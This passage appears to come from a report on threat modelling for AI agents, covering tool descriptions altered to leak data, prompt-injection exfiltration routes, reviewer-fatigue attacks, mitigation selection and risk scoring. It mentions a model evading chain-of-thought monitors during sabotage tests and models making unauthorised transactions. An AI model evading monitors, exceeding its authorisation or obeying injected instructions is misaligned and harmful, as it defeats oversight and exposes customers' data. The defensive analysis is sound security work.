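Unused access also still adds to the number of possible thefts. Suppose the support company connected the team chat for a three-month project and left it connected afterwards. The chat doubled the number of combinations from 12 to 24, so half of the possible thefts depend on a tool that nobody needs any more.

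### Tool descriptions that change after approval

A tool's description is part of the prompt, so a company that approves a tool also approves text that its model will read. The tool's provider can often change that text after the approval.

Suppose the support company approves a parcel-tracking tool described as returning a parcel's status. Months later, the provider changes the description to tell the agent to include the customer's full record with every request "to improve matching". The tool still returns correct results, and the data flow diagram still shows the same two arrows. But the agent may now send private records to the provider during ordinary work.

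The malicious companion tools that Li, Cui and colleagues tested also relied on persuasive descriptions. But those tools were malicious from the start, so a careful reviewer could have rejected them. A provider who changes the description after approval avoids that review. A tool's code can also change after approval. Kim and colleagues group hostile tool code with hostile descriptions in one category of attack, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns about tools that load new software packages while they run.

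Comparing a tool's current description with the approved one would reveal the first kind of change but not the second. Attacks on tools, MCP and agents' actions formed the largest group of distinct attacks in the collection reviewed by Truong-Le and colleagues. The size of that group reflects how many varieties researchers have documented, and is weak evidence of how often criminals use them.

### New models, settings and prompts

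Replacing the model can change an agent's weaknesses without changing anything on the diagram. Anthropic's results for its own models include several cases where the ranking of two models reverses from one test to another. Moving from Claude Sonnet 5 to Opus 5, both with extended thinking, would have reduced the success rate of attacks through the computer's screen from 2.25% to 0.54%, but raised the rate in the browsing test from 0.93% to 3.70%.

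A model's settings can also affect its vulnerability, and the effect can differ by task. Turning off extended thinking in Claude Opus 4.8 raised the attack success rate in coding from 7.03% to 17.44%, but lowered it in browsing from 31.5% to 17.8%. These figures exclude extra safeguards, which would shrink the differences. VentureBeat reports a similar contrast between tasks for Claude Opus 4.6, which resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test, while 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when it operated a graphical interface. A team that tested one kind of work therefore can't assume that the result applies to another.

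Training meant to make a model safer can also backfire. Zorz reports a case in which training agents on more prompt injections made them easier to hijack.

An upgrade can also weaken a protection the company relies on. Astra resists prompt injection better than Sol, but OpenAI found it less likely to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that precedes its answers. Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. These findings come mostly from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show that it would do so in normal use. But a company that reads its agent's reasoning to detect hijacking would need to retest that control after the upgrade.

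Prompts need the same care. OpenAI put its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and measured how often they took actions the user had not authorised. Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests without a written policy on when to ask for confirmation, and in 7.4% with the policy in its instructions. Deleting that policy to shorten a long prompt could undo most of this improvement, even if no tools changed.

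### The cost of reviewing each change

Adding a seventh tool to the support desk creates 12 new ordered pairs of tools. If a reviewer needs 15 minutes per pair, that is three hours of work. Changing any one tool's description means reviewing its 12 pairs again, and switching to a new model means reviewing all 42, which takes more than ten hours.

Frequent changes add to the review time. Suppose each tool changes four times a year, and so does the model. A team with seven tools would do 504 pair reviews a year, which would take 126 hours at 15 minutes each. With fourteen tools, it would do 2,184 reviews in 546 hours, more than four times as long. The 15 minutes is an assumption, but a different figure would not change the ratio.

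The short list of facts and rules takes much less work to maintain. When someone adds or changes a tool, the reviewer asks whether it can bring in outside text, read private data or send data out. A calculator adds 12 pairs but no rules, while a second customer database adds one rule. A new model doesn't change the rules, because they already cover the possibility that a model follows a hostile instruction, but any estimate of how often it would do so needs new tests.

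## How many mitigations are needed, and which ones

Once a team has listed the threats, it has to decide how many controls to build. Published lists of mitigations for agents contain a hundred or more because they match each threat with several kinds of control in several parts of the system. But at the support desk, two mitigations would be enough to stop all 24 possible thefts, although a different set of three might cost the company less.

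### Two long lists

*Mitigation Catalog*, part of the MAESTRO playbook, sorts 118 controls into four types. It lists 36 preventive controls, which stop an attack; 32 detective controls, which reveal it; 26 corrective controls, which help the company recover; and 24 deterrent controls, which discourage people from attacking. Of the 118, 104 belong to one of MAESTRO's seven layers and 14 apply across layers.

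Many controls can apply to a single threat. The catalogue lists 15 against memory poisoning, the threat behind the hostile note that the support agent saved after reading a supplier's price list. For example, the company could check each document's signature before the agent can search it, log every write to the memory store, or restore an earlier copy of the store after an attack. Not all of these would help, since a signature check might well accept a price list that came from the supplier's real account.

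The list would be much longer if every threat needed a control of each type in each layer. The playbook has 45 threats, excluding two placeholders in its numbered list of 47. With four types and seven layers, each threat would need 28 controls, for a total of 1,260. An analyst could also divide controls by stage of the agent's work, as Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) do in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, with controls such as filters for what the agent reads, checks on its plans and limits on its actions.

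The catalogue has fewer than a tenth of those 1,260 controls, partly because one control can address many threats. Its instructions call for at least one preventive and one detective control for each threat that a team rates critical or high. A team with 20 such threats has 40 requirements to meet, but a single log of tool calls might meet a dozen of them.

OWASP groups its mitigations into six playbooks, each for a family of threats. The playbooks contain 105 measures, of which 42 are proactive, 28 reactive and 35 detective. Seven measures repeat another word for word, and six of these are in the playbook on protecting human reviewers, which has only 13 measures. Others differ almost only in wording, such as logging all tool interactions and keeping detailed logs of tool calls. OWASP acknowledges that some mitigations overlap across playbooks.

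Both lists help a team check that it has not forgotten a kind of control, but they don't rank controls by how many attacks each one stops. A team with time to build only three has to decide which ones itself.

### Stopping 24 thefts with two restrictions

Each of the support desk's 24 possible thefts needs a tool in each of the three roles, so the company can stop them all by restricting both sensitive readers, all three outbound tools, or all four untrusted sources.

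To prevent theft, the restrictions have to cover every tool in at least one of these roles, because one unrestricted tool in each role is enough for a theft. The minimum number of restrictions is therefore the number of tools in the role with the fewest, which is two at the support desk.

| Tools | Possible thefts | Fewest restrictions that stop them all |
|---|---|---|
| Mail reader, database, mail sender | 1 | 1 |
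| With the web browser | 4 | 1 |
| With the shared drive | 12 | 2 |
| With the team chat | 24 | 2 |
| Ten times as many tools in each role | 24,000 | 20 |

For data theft, mitigations do not multiply in the same way as threats. Adding the team chat doubled the number of possible thefts but required no new restrictions. With ten times as many tools, there are a thousand times as many possible thefts but only ten times as many restrictions.

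Each new tool can still enlarge the mitigation surface, which is all the places in a system where a mitigation might be needed. For data theft, the desk has nine such places, one for each role each tool plays, and a new tool can add up to three. Someone has to examine each new tool and restrict it if it plays the role the company has decided to close.

The smallest number of restrictions may not be the cheapest. Suppose the company estimates how many hours of staff time each restriction would cost per week:

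| Role to close | Restrictions, with hours lost per week | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive readers | The database returns only the record of the customer who wrote (10), and the drive hides the contracts (6) | 16 |
| Outbound tools | A clerk checks and sends each email (7), the browser opens only couriers' sites (1), and a clerk approves chat messages (2) | 10 |
| Untrusted sources | Clerks screen every incoming email (20), web page (2), supplier's file (4) and guest's message (3) | 29 |

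With these invented figures, three restrictions on outbound tools cost less than two on tools that read sensitive data. The company could also stop the agent from reading strangers' text, but then it couldn't answer customers' mail, which is what the company bought it to do.

If a company closes only one role, a single mistake can leave thefts possible. For example, if the shared drive can also send data out and nobody has noticed, eight thefts remain possible after the company restricts the other three outbound tools. To put two controls in the way of every theft, the company has to close two roles, which takes at least five restrictions. That number also grows only in proportion to the number of tools, as long as the mix of roles stays the same.

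### Minimum hitting set

The support desk is an easy case because all its thefts have the same structure. An agent that can also run code, pay refunds and save notes is open to many different attacks, and the controls that stop one may have no effect on another. To choose controls, an analyst can list, for each attack, every control that would stop it. A hitting set is a selection that includes at least one control from every list, and a minimum hitting set is the smallest such selection.

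Checking whether a set of controls stops every attack is quick, but finding the smallest such set can take very long. Thirty possible controls give more than a billion (2^30) sets. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. It remains NP-hard even if each attack has only two controls, either of which would stop it. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and software can often solve practical ones exactly.

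The greedy method is simpler. The analyst picks the control that stops the most attacks, crosses those attacks off the list, and repeats until none are left. At the support desk, the analyst first restricts one sensitive reader, which stops 12 thefts, and then the other, which stops the remaining 12.

The greedy method doesn't always find the smallest set of controls. Suppose there are six attacks. Control A stops attacks 2, 3, 5 and 6, control B stops 1, 2 and 3, and control C stops 4, 5 and 6. The greedy method starts with A because it stops the most attacks. It then needs B for attack 1 and C for attack 4, so it selects all three controls, although B and C alone would stop all six attacks.

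However, the greedy method's error is limited. If some set of c controls stops all n attacks, then at every step at least one of those controls stops at least 1/c of the remaining attacks, and the greedy method's choice stops at least as many. After t choices, at most n(1-1/c)^t attacks remain, which is less than one by the time t reaches c times the natural logarithm of n. The greedy method therefore needs at most about three times as many controls as the best selection for 24 attacks, and at most about ten times as many for 24,000.

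To account for lost time, the analyst picks the control that stops the most attacks per hour lost. With the hours in the table, the analyst restricts the browser's outbound role first, then the chat's and finally the mail sender's. These restrictions stop every theft with the fewest hours lost.

The calculation treats every control as if it always worked, and it covers only the attacks on the list. Counting hours also leaves out some losses. If the database returns only the writer's own record, the agent can no longer help someone who asks about a gift that another person ordered, and the company may care about that more than about the clerk's time.

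### Stolen customer data at a booking company

Removing some of an attacker's routes may not reduce the risk at all. Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *MATRA* with a method for modelling threats to agents. In their example, a developer who runs a small online booking service gives instructions to an OpenClaw agent through Telegram, a messaging app. The agent reads and answers customers' email. It can also browse the web, send messages, edit files, save memories and run shell commands, which it uses to query the live customer database. By default, it does not run in a sandbox.

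The method starts with the developer rating how badly the business would suffer if someone read, altered or blocked each of its assets. The researchers identified seven assets and derived nine harmful scenarios, eight of them with a high impact. In one scenario, a malicious customer steals other customers' personal data and booking records. This attacker has little technical skill but can reach the agent legitimately, because the agent is supposed to read customers' mail.

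The theft is the root of an attack tree, and it requires the customer both to manipulate the model and to get the data out. Each of these objectives branches into techniques, and each technique into concrete routes through this system. To manipulate the model, the customer emails an attachment with instructions hidden in, for example, invisible characters. The agent then looks up customer records, which can leave the system by several routes.

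| Route out | No sandbox | With the sandbox | With the sandbox and both added controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shell command sends the data to a web server | High | Low | Low |
| The agent emails the data | High | High | Low |
| The agent's Telegram reply includes an image with the data in its web address, and the app loads it automatically | High | High | Low |
| The reply includes a link with the data in its web address, and the developer has to click it | Moderate | Moderate | Low |

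The levels show how likely each route is to succeed. In the full method, the analyst also compares the attacker's skill with the skill each route requires, then uses a lookup table to combine the two ratings into one likelihood.

Next comes the likelihood of the whole scenario. Within an objective, the method takes the highest likelihood of any route, because an attacker will choose the easiest. Across objectives, it takes the lowest, because the theft fails if either objective fails:

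likelihood of theft = min(highest manipulation route, highest route out)

Another table combines likelihood with impact. For a high-impact scenario, the risk is 3 if the likelihood is low, 6 if it is moderate and 9 if it is high.

Without a sandbox, both objectives have a high likelihood, so the risk is 9. The developer then moves shell commands into a sandbox that has no network access. This blocks the first route, but the mail tool runs outside the sandbox, and Telegram still loads images. The most likely route out therefore still has a high likelihood, and the risk stays at 9.

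To lower the risk, the developer has to add two more controls. An allow-list limits the addresses the agent can write to, and output sanitisation removes or rewrites web addresses that carry data before the reply reaches Telegram. With both in place, the likelihood of data leaving is low for every route. The likelihood of manipulation is still high, because the agent has to read customers' mail, but the risk depends on the lower of the two likelihoods, so it falls to 3.

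If the developer added only one of these controls, the risk would stay at 9, because either email or images would remain open. A team that judged controls only by their immediate effect on the score might remove the sandbox as useless, even though the score cannot fall to 3 without it. Van hamme and colleagues therefore recommend looking at all feasible routes as well as the easiest one.

The final score of 3 looks too low. The attacker is a customer, so an allow-list that permits replies to customers would presumably include the attacker's address, and the agent could send the stolen records in an ordinary reply. The browser also runs outside the sandbox, and it isn't clear that either added control would stop it from opening a web address that contains customer data. The score also depends on the skill ratings. Under the method's tables, if a way of getting the data out requires little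 skill, its likelihood stays moderate even with an effective control, and the risk would then be 6.

All the likelihoods are expert judgements, not measured by attacking the agent. The researchers use only three levels and record a rating for each route, so another analyst can see and challenge it. They also warn that their rule may underestimate the risk when several moderate routes interact.

### Other harms need other controls

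Another scenario has no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent writes a database command that leaves out the "unpaid" condition, so it cancels every booking older than 90 days. Customers receive cancellation notices, and the payment system tries to refund transactions that were already complete.

This scenario also has two objectives, though they are really conditions because nobody intends the harm. The model has to make the mistake, which Van hamme and colleagues rate as moderately likely, and the faulty command has to change the data, which they rate as highly likely. The lower rating is moderate, so the risk is 6. If the developer gives the agent a read-only database account, the command fails and the risk falls to 3.

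In this case, a single control is enough because every harmful command needs write permission. But the control also prevents the agent from cancelling the bookings the developer asked it to cancel. Van hamme and colleagues mention a less restrictive option, in which the database holds each change until a person confirms it.

The read-only account wouldn't prevent the theft, since a thief only needs to read the data. It also wouldn't help if a hostile web page told the agent to run an enormous query that takes the booking site down. The researchers rate that risk at 9 and reduce it to 3 with a time limit on queries, a check of each query's expected resource use and a limit on connections. The sandbox doesn't help with either database problem, because the agent must reach the database to do its work.

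These cases suggest that the number of controls depends more on the number of different harms than on the number of routes to each. Some controls help against several threats. Stealing access keys or source code also requires a way to get the data out, so the controls that protect customer records would make those thefts harder too.

### Overlap and shared weaknesses

If the support company has a clerk check every outgoing email and then adds an allow-list of recipients, both controls cover the same eight thefts, those that use the mail sender. The allow-list helps if the clerk is careless, but it does nothing about the 16 thefts that use the browser or the chat, so the company may still have no control on those routes.

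Two controls on the same route help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose that each of two filters misses 10% of hostile messages. If their failures are independent, only 1% of messages get past both, but if they miss exactly the same messages, 10% still get through. Two language models that screen the same text may well miss the same messages, particularly if they were trained on similar examples. An allow-list fails for other reasons, such as someone adding an address by mistake, so combining a filter with an allow-list works better than combining it with another filter.

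One control can also interfere with another. The MAESTRO catalogue includes both encrypting messages between agents and monitoring those messages for stolen data. A monitor on the network cannot read encrypted messages, so the company has to put it at an endpoint, where the messages are readable, or give it the keys.

### What controls cost in time and function

*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) tests four simple controls, each for a different problem, on a small agent running GPT-5.1. The agent could read and write files, run shell commands, make web requests and run pipelines (automated sequences of scripts). Goel ran each test ten times without the control and ten times with it.

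| Problem | Control | Unsafe runs without it | Unsafe runs with it | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent uses the shell when it only needs to read or write files | Allow-list of tools | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | +36.4 seconds |
| The agent follows hostile instructions in a file | Content filter | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | +3,218.6 seconds |
| The agent reads secrets stored in its environment | Removing the secrets | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | +22.7 seconds |
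| A pipeline script sends secrets out | Policy check | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | -207.9 seconds |

The content filter was the least effective control and by far the slowest, because the agent kept retrying when the filter removed text. This result contradicts Goel's rating elsewhere in the paper of the delay from this kind of filtering as low. The policy check made the agent faster because the agent made fewer exploratory tool calls. A team therefore can't assume that each added control will slow the agent down, or guess the size of any delay.

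The tests are too small to settle much else. The content filter's improvement from nine unsafe runs to five could be chance. The allow-list reduced completed tasks from seven to six, a difference of one run. Goel tested the controls separately, so the results don't show how they would interact.

False alarms add up over a long task. Suppose a check wrongly blocks a harmless step 1% of the time, and the company applies it to every tool request and every result. An agent that makes 100 tool calls in a turn goes through 200 checks. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%. The agent may then stop, try again or ask a clerk for help.

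### Controls that need protection

Controls are also parts of the system, so an attacker can target them. The MAESTRO catalogue lists 14 controls for layer 5, which covers logs and monitoring, and at least ten of them help keep logs trustworthy or human review effective. For example, one control compares the log with records from other systems to find missing entries, and another flags reviewers who approve everything.

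OWASP describes an attack on human reviewers in which a prompt injection makes an agent submit thousands of minor approval requests. The tired reviewers start to approve everything, including a large fraudulent payment. OWASP's remedies include approving low-risk requests automatically and using an AI score to put the riskiest requests first. Both reduce the workload, but they give the attacker a new target, because a harmful request that gets a low score may never reach a person.

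A log of the support agent's tool calls contains copies of customer records. If the company lets the agent search this log, the search becomes a third tool that reads sensitive data, and the number of possible thefts rises from 24 to 36. The company can avoid this by denying the agent access to the log, or by removing personal data from the log before storing it.

Several of OWASP's measures require approval from other agents, for example before an agent saves something to long-term memory. Each reviewing agent adds channels to the system, and because it has to read the suspicious text, that text might fool it too. The review can still help, particularly if the reviewer has no tools that can do harm, but the company has to include the reviewer in its threat model.

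### The case against defending every interface

In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA and the security company Lakera AI argue against putting defences at every point where an attack might enter or spread. They consider this approach expensive and fragile, and say it slows the agent down and can give a company a false sense of security. Checks on the format of tool calls can block legitimate requests that nobody foresaw, filters on retrieved documents can discard relevant ones, and limits on the number of steps can interrupt long tasks.

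One recommended approach is to find the weakest points first and concentrate the defences there. Inserting hostile text between two components and measuring its effect at each later stage reveals these points. If the text were instead planted in a document that the search might not return, a failed attack would not show which component had stopped it.

They applied this to an NVIDIA research assistant that writes reports from documents and web searches, with 2,310 runs across 22 attack scenarios. They scored how far the attack had succeeded at three stages of each run, from 0 to 1. The average score for hostile text in retrieved sources fell from 0.38 at the first stage to 0.17 in the final report, while the score for harmful requests from users rose slightly, from 0.42 to 0.44. The assistant's later stages therefore already weakened attacks through retrieved sources but not harmful requests,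 which needed a separate defence.

The researchers then added rules to the prompts of two stages. They also added a guard model, a small model that screens text for harmful content, to the last stage. The share of 2,200 harmful user requests that succeeded fell from 24.0% to 3.7%, and the researchers describe the added delay as modest. In a separate test, prompt rules alone roughly halved the average score for attacks that tried to insert links or unrelated text into a report, but every type of attack in that test still succeeded at least once.

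This is good evidence that a few defences can help a great deal, but weaker evidence that defending every interface is a mistake. The researchers did not build a version with defences at every interface, so nobody can compare the two on safety, speed or cost. Also, the 2,200 requests were attempts to get harmful content from the assistant, and a defence that works against those may do little against data theft.

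Ghosh and colleagues say that nobody can predict where risks will appear in a system that behaves differently from run to run, and they give this as a reason not to defend every interface. That unpredictability is equally a reason to distrust a short list of weak points. Their recommendation depends on retesting as the system changes, which they also advise.

Their research assistant follows a fixed sequence of steps, so they could see which step let an attack through. The support agent has no fixed sequence, but all its tool calls pass through the program around the model. The company could enforce its restrictions on the mail sender, browser and chat in that program. It would then maintain one component instead of three, but a mistake in that component could open all three routes.

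## Why ranking threats one at a time fails, and what replaces it

When a team can't build every control at once, it usually ranks the threats and deals with the worst first. Ranking was difficult even before agents, because the lists were often too long to assess properly and common scoring methods can put threats in the wrong order. Agents make it harder because most scores describe one threat to one component, while many attacks on an agent use several components.

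### Long lists before agents

Security researchers call the first problem "threat explosion". In *Efficiency and Automation in Threat Analysis of Software Systems*, Tuma (2021) cites evidence that a STRIDE analysis of a handful of components can produce 50 to 60 threats. Her thesis also describes an experiment she ran with Riccardo Scandariato, in which teams of master's students analysed the same system. Their diagrams averaged 26 data flows, six processes, four data stores and three outside people or systems.

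STRIDE has a table of which threat categories apply to which parts of a diagram. With this table, a diagram of that size has 132 possible threats, compared with 234 if all six categories applied to every part. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) explains that the table exists to limit threat explosion.

About 30% of the threats the students reported were duplicates, partly because teams invented threats to fill every cell of the table. Duplicates aside, the lists were still unreliable, with an average of 60% of threats correct.

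Professionals had a similar problem. Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, watched a team of three at an automotive company use STRIDE on a system for updating a truck's software from a phone. The team listed 27 threats, but for 15 of them it gave neither a realistic attack nor a specific weakness. In one entry, it wrote "The phone can be hacked" without explaining how. Most of the 15 were minor, but a second team studying the same system rated one of them high priority and described the attack in full.

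STRIDE gives a team no way to decide which threats to deal with first. *TRACE* (2026), which compares threat modelling methods, lists this among STRIDE's weaknesses, along with threat explosion. Teams therefore add a separate scoring method.

### What matrices, DREAD and CVSS score

A risk matrix is a table with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. The analyst rates each threat on both scales, for example as low, medium or high, and reads its priority from the cell where the two ratings meet. Some versions number the ratings and multiply them.

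DREAD, a companion to STRIDE, scores five things: how much damage an attack would do, how reliably an attacker can reproduce it, how easy it is to carry out, how many users it affects and how easily someone could discover it. The analyst usually averages the five scores. According to *TRACE*, DREAD fell out of official use because the ratings were too subjective. Agents would make the ratings even more subjective. If a malicious email fools the model one time in 20, a single attempt will probably fail, but an attacker who sends 100 emails will probably succeed, so two careful analysts could give the attack opposite ratings for reproducibility.

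The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a known flaw from 0 to 10. Its base score depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw, how complicated the attack is, what privileges it requires, whether a user has to take part, and how badly it affects confidentiality, integrity and availability. It doesn't estimate how likely anyone is to attack a particular company. Even with these criteria, scorers can disagree. The two published scores for EchoLeak fall in different bands, "critical" and "high".

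### How a matrix can reverse the order

Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a risk matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. He also found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps less than 10%.

Suppose a risk matrix counts a likelihood of 20% to 60% as medium and a loss above $100,000 as high impact. It rates a 59% chance of losing $95,000 as medium on both scales, and gives a higher priority to a 21% chance of losing $105,000 because the impact is high. Yet the expected loss is about $56,000 for the first threat and only about $22,000 for the second.

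The same thing can happen wherever two neighbouring cells have different priorities. If two cells cover likelihoods from a to b and meet at an impact of d, a threat with an impact just below d and a likelihood near b has a risk of almost b × d. A threat with an impact just above d and a likelihood near a has a risk of only about a × d, yet it gets the higher priority. Narrower bands make these errors smaller but don't eliminate them.

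The errors are worst when the most likely threats do the least damage. The following figures are invented. Both scales run from 0 to 1, and the matrix is divided at 0.5.

| Threat | Likelihood | Impact | Risk (likelihood × impact) | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junk mail wastes the agent's time | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.09 | Medium |
| Someone steals the whole customer database | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.09 | Medium |
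| Someone steals a few customers' records | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.14 | Low |

The matrix ranks the largest risk last because its likelihood and impact are both below 0.5. If every threat's likelihood and impact add up to 0.75, as they do here, every low-priority threat is a bigger risk than every medium-priority one. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's proof, notes that a random order can be better than a matrix when likelihood falls as impact rises. Security teams may well face this pattern, since severe incidents are rarer than minor ones.

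### Scores for parts, harm from paths

Cox's proof assumes that the analyst has the right things to compare, which isn't guaranteed with agents. None of the support desk's tools has a flaw, so a team collecting CVSS scores would find nothing to score, even though the tools allow 24 different thefts. CVSS guidance lets analysts score several vulnerabilities as a chain, but only after someone has found the chain.

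Scoring each part separately can also make it harder to see how one problem leads to another. In the test by Zambare and colleagues, poisoned data had one of the lowest scores, but it triggered the overload, which had the highest score.

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) tries to make scores fit agents better. It combines a CVSS score with ratings for features that can make an agent more dangerous, such as how freely it acts, what tools it has and whether it remembers earlier sessions. The same prompt injection should then score higher in an agent that can issue refunds than in a chatbot that can only generate text.

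This could help a company compare its agents, but it is less useful for ranking the threats to one of them. If the analyst rates the features once for the whole agent, every threat gets the same adjustment, so their order doesn't change. The ratings also depend on experts' views of how much each feature adds to the danger. To validate them, researchers would have to score many agents in advance and check whether attacks on the high-scoring ones did more harm.

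Toxic flow analysis, which the security company Invariant Labs introduced in 2025, addresses paths more directly by mapping the sequences in which an agent could call its tools. It labels each tool by how far its content can be trusted, how sensitive its data is and whether it can send data out. A sequence is toxic if, for example, it has all three elements of the lethal trifecta. At the support desk, this analysis would reveal all 24 thefts, including those in which each tool looks harmless.

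The experiments on tool combinations support looking for such flows. They give less support to ranking flows by labels alone, because the chains that Zhao and colleagues tested all covered the same three roles but had very different success rates. A path score also needs evidence of how often each path succeeds.

### Unknown likelihoods and attackers who choose

That evidence is hard to get. Success rates vary greatly with the model, the task and the number of attempts, and laboratory tests can't show how many people will attack a given company. Suppose the theft of all customer records would cost the support company $1 million and has a 1% to 20% chance of happening each year, while a mistaken bulk refund would cost $200,000 and has a 10% to 30% chance. The expected yearly cost is then $10,000 to $200,000 for the theft and $20,000 to $60,000 for the refund, so either could be the bigger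 risk, which a single score for each would hide.

Likelihoods also depend on what attackers know. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) criticises using methods developed for engineered systems to estimate terrorism risk. A pump fails for physical reasons, but terrorists can research different attacks before they choose one. The same objection applies to prompt injection, arguably with more force, because testing a hostile email costs almost nothing.

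A team can avoid part of this problem by starting with the assets it would least like to lose. An asset is anything worth protecting, such as a customer database. Teams often know more about the value of their data than about their attackers. Tuma and her colleagues developed eSTRIDE, an asset-centric version of STRIDE, around this approach.

The team first lists its assets and rates how important it is to keep each one confidential, accurate and available. It then follows each important asset through the system, from source to destination, and looks only for threats to the properties that matter most. In the truck example, protecting the update from alteration was vital, but keeping it secret was less important. The team could therefore skip information disclosure threats, though it still had to consider whether someone could impersonate the truck's equipment.

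Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues compared the two methods in a longer version of *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, which added a second automotive company. At each company, one team used STRIDE and another used eSTRIDE on the same system.

| Company and method | Total time | Correct threats | High-priority threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced company, STRIDE | 3 h 50 min | 12 | 4 |
| Experienced company, eSTRIDE | 5 h 10 min | 13 | 8 |
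| Less experienced company, STRIDE | 7 h | 40 | 6 |
| Less experienced company, eSTRIDE | 5 h 45 min | 32 | 15 |

The eSTRIDE teams found at least twice as many high-priority threats as the STRIDE teams, though both found correct threats at a similar hourly rate. This is better evidence than most methods in this field have, but it comes from only four teams with 15 participants in total. The researchers who designed eSTRIDE also decided which threats were high priority. At the second company, the STRIDE team found two high-priority threats that the eSTRIDE team missed.

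The researchers didn't test the method's assumption that serious threats lie close to important assets, and it may not hold for an agent. The support mailbox holds nothing worth stealing, so a team that follows customer records from the database to the mail sender might never examine it, even though the attacker's instructions enter there. For an agent, the team also has to follow any text that could influence what happens to the asset.

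*Threat Modeling for AI*, by Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), instead starts with all the vulnerabilities a team has already found, both ordinary software flaws and weaknesses specific to AI. For each one, the team records what it would let an attacker do to eight types of asset, such as the model's inputs, outputs and training data. The paper distinguishes nine such abilities, from observing how often the system uses an asset to changing the asset at will.

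These records help the team see how attacks combine. For example, an attacker who can rewrite an MCP tool's description can add text to the model's input and so influence its output. The team can then look up which attacks need that ability without reanalysing the whole product for each one.

The advantage of this approach is that the record links a minor flaw in a tool description to everything the model produces, which shows that the flaw is not minor. eSTRIDE, by contrast, is mainly a way to shorten the list. The researchers apply the approach to a system that answers questions from a company's documents. Such a case study can show that a method is usable, but not that it ranks threats better than another method would.

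### When many threats tie

Even when ratings are accurate, coarse scales give many threats the same score. A matrix with three numbered bands on each side has only six possible products: 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9. If a team scores the support desk's 24 thefts this way, at least four must share a score. With five bands there are 14 possible products, so at least ten of the 132 threats in an average student diagram would share a score.

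In practice, the ties at the support desk would be much larger. All 24 thefts involve customer records or contracts, and all depend on the same model following hostile text, so an analyst could easily rate them all as high impact and medium likelihood.

When threats tie, it makes more sense to ask which tools they have in common than to add decimal places to their scores, because one restriction can then stop several of them. The extra precision would be false unless the team had measured the difference.

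### Fixing the top five of 24 paths

A team that ignores what the paths have in common and fixes them in order may get little for its work. Suppose each of the 24 thefts has a 5% chance of working within a year, and the outcomes are independent. The chance that at least one works is

1 - 0.95^24 ≈ 71%.

If the company fixes the top five paths on its list, 19 remain, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 - 0.95^19, or about 62%. It would have to fix 11 paths to bring that chance below 50%, and 22 to bring it below 10%.

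These figures are only an illustration, because real paths share parts and so aren't independent. At the other extreme, all 24 thefts could depend on a single event, such as the model obeying one particular trick, with everything else certain to work. The chance that any theft works would then be 5%, and fixing five of the paths wouldn't change it.

A more realistic calculation lies between these extremes. Suppose that a theft needs one success in each of three roles (untrusted source, sensitive reader and outbound tool), and that each tool has the same independent chance of succeeding in each role it plays. If every path has a 5% chance of working, each success has a chance of about 37%, since 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 is about 0.05. With four untrusted sources, two sensitive readers and three outbound tools, the chance that at least one theft works is about 38%.

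| Restriction | Thefts prevented | Chance that at least one theft still works |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 38% |
| One untrusted source | 6 | 34% |
| One outbound tool | 8 | 30% |
| One sensitive reader | 12 | 23% |
| Both sensitive readers | 24 | 0% |

Ranking controls instead of threats gives the team a useful order even though all 24 thefts are equally likely. The numbers are still invented, and the zero in the last row assumes that the restrictions never fail. The order can also mislead a team that looks at one step at a time. In *MATRA*, the sandbox appeared useless until the developer added two other controls.

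All these calculations treat attacks as chance events, but an attacker who finds one route closed may take another. Suppose a thief has time for one attempt to send data out, with a 12% chance of success by email, 10% through the browser and 9% through the chat. If the company blocks email, the thief switches to the browser. The company has removed a 12% threat, but the thief's chance of success has fallen by only two percentage points.

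### Scores that expire

A ranking that is correct on the day of the review can also be wrong a month later. When the support desk had only its original three tools, there was one way to use the mail sender in a theft. With all six tools, there are eight. The mail sender's code is the same and it has no new flaw, so nobody would have a reason to update a score that describes the mail sender alone.

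Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, suggest scoring each of an agent's actions just before the agent takes it. Their program considers the action's circumstances and rates it from 0 to 1 on several dimensions, such as privacy, consent and how easily someone could reverse it. A language model can produce the ratings, and a person can correct them. The program then combines the ratings into a score from 0 to 100:

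score = 100 × sum of (weight × rating) / sum of weights

In one suggested set of thresholds, the program approves actions that score below 30, applies safeguards to those from 30 to 60, and refers anything higher to a person. In the main example, an agent is about to submit someone's personal details to an unfamiliar website. The action scores 58, so the agent first confirms the email address and checks the user's identity.

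Scoring an action at the moment it is taken lets the score reflect what has just happened. If the program's input showed that the support agent had read a stranger's email a minute ago, the program could give the next outgoing message a higher score. But AURA's basic unit is a single action, so someone has to make sure that the input includes the relevant history.

The average can also hide a serious problem. Suppose there are ten equally weighted dimensions, and an action scores 1 for privacy and 0 for everything else. Its overall score is 10, so under those thresholds the program would approve it. To catch such cases, Satta Chiris and Mishra also measure how unevenly the risk is spread, and they recommend a review when one dimension stands out.

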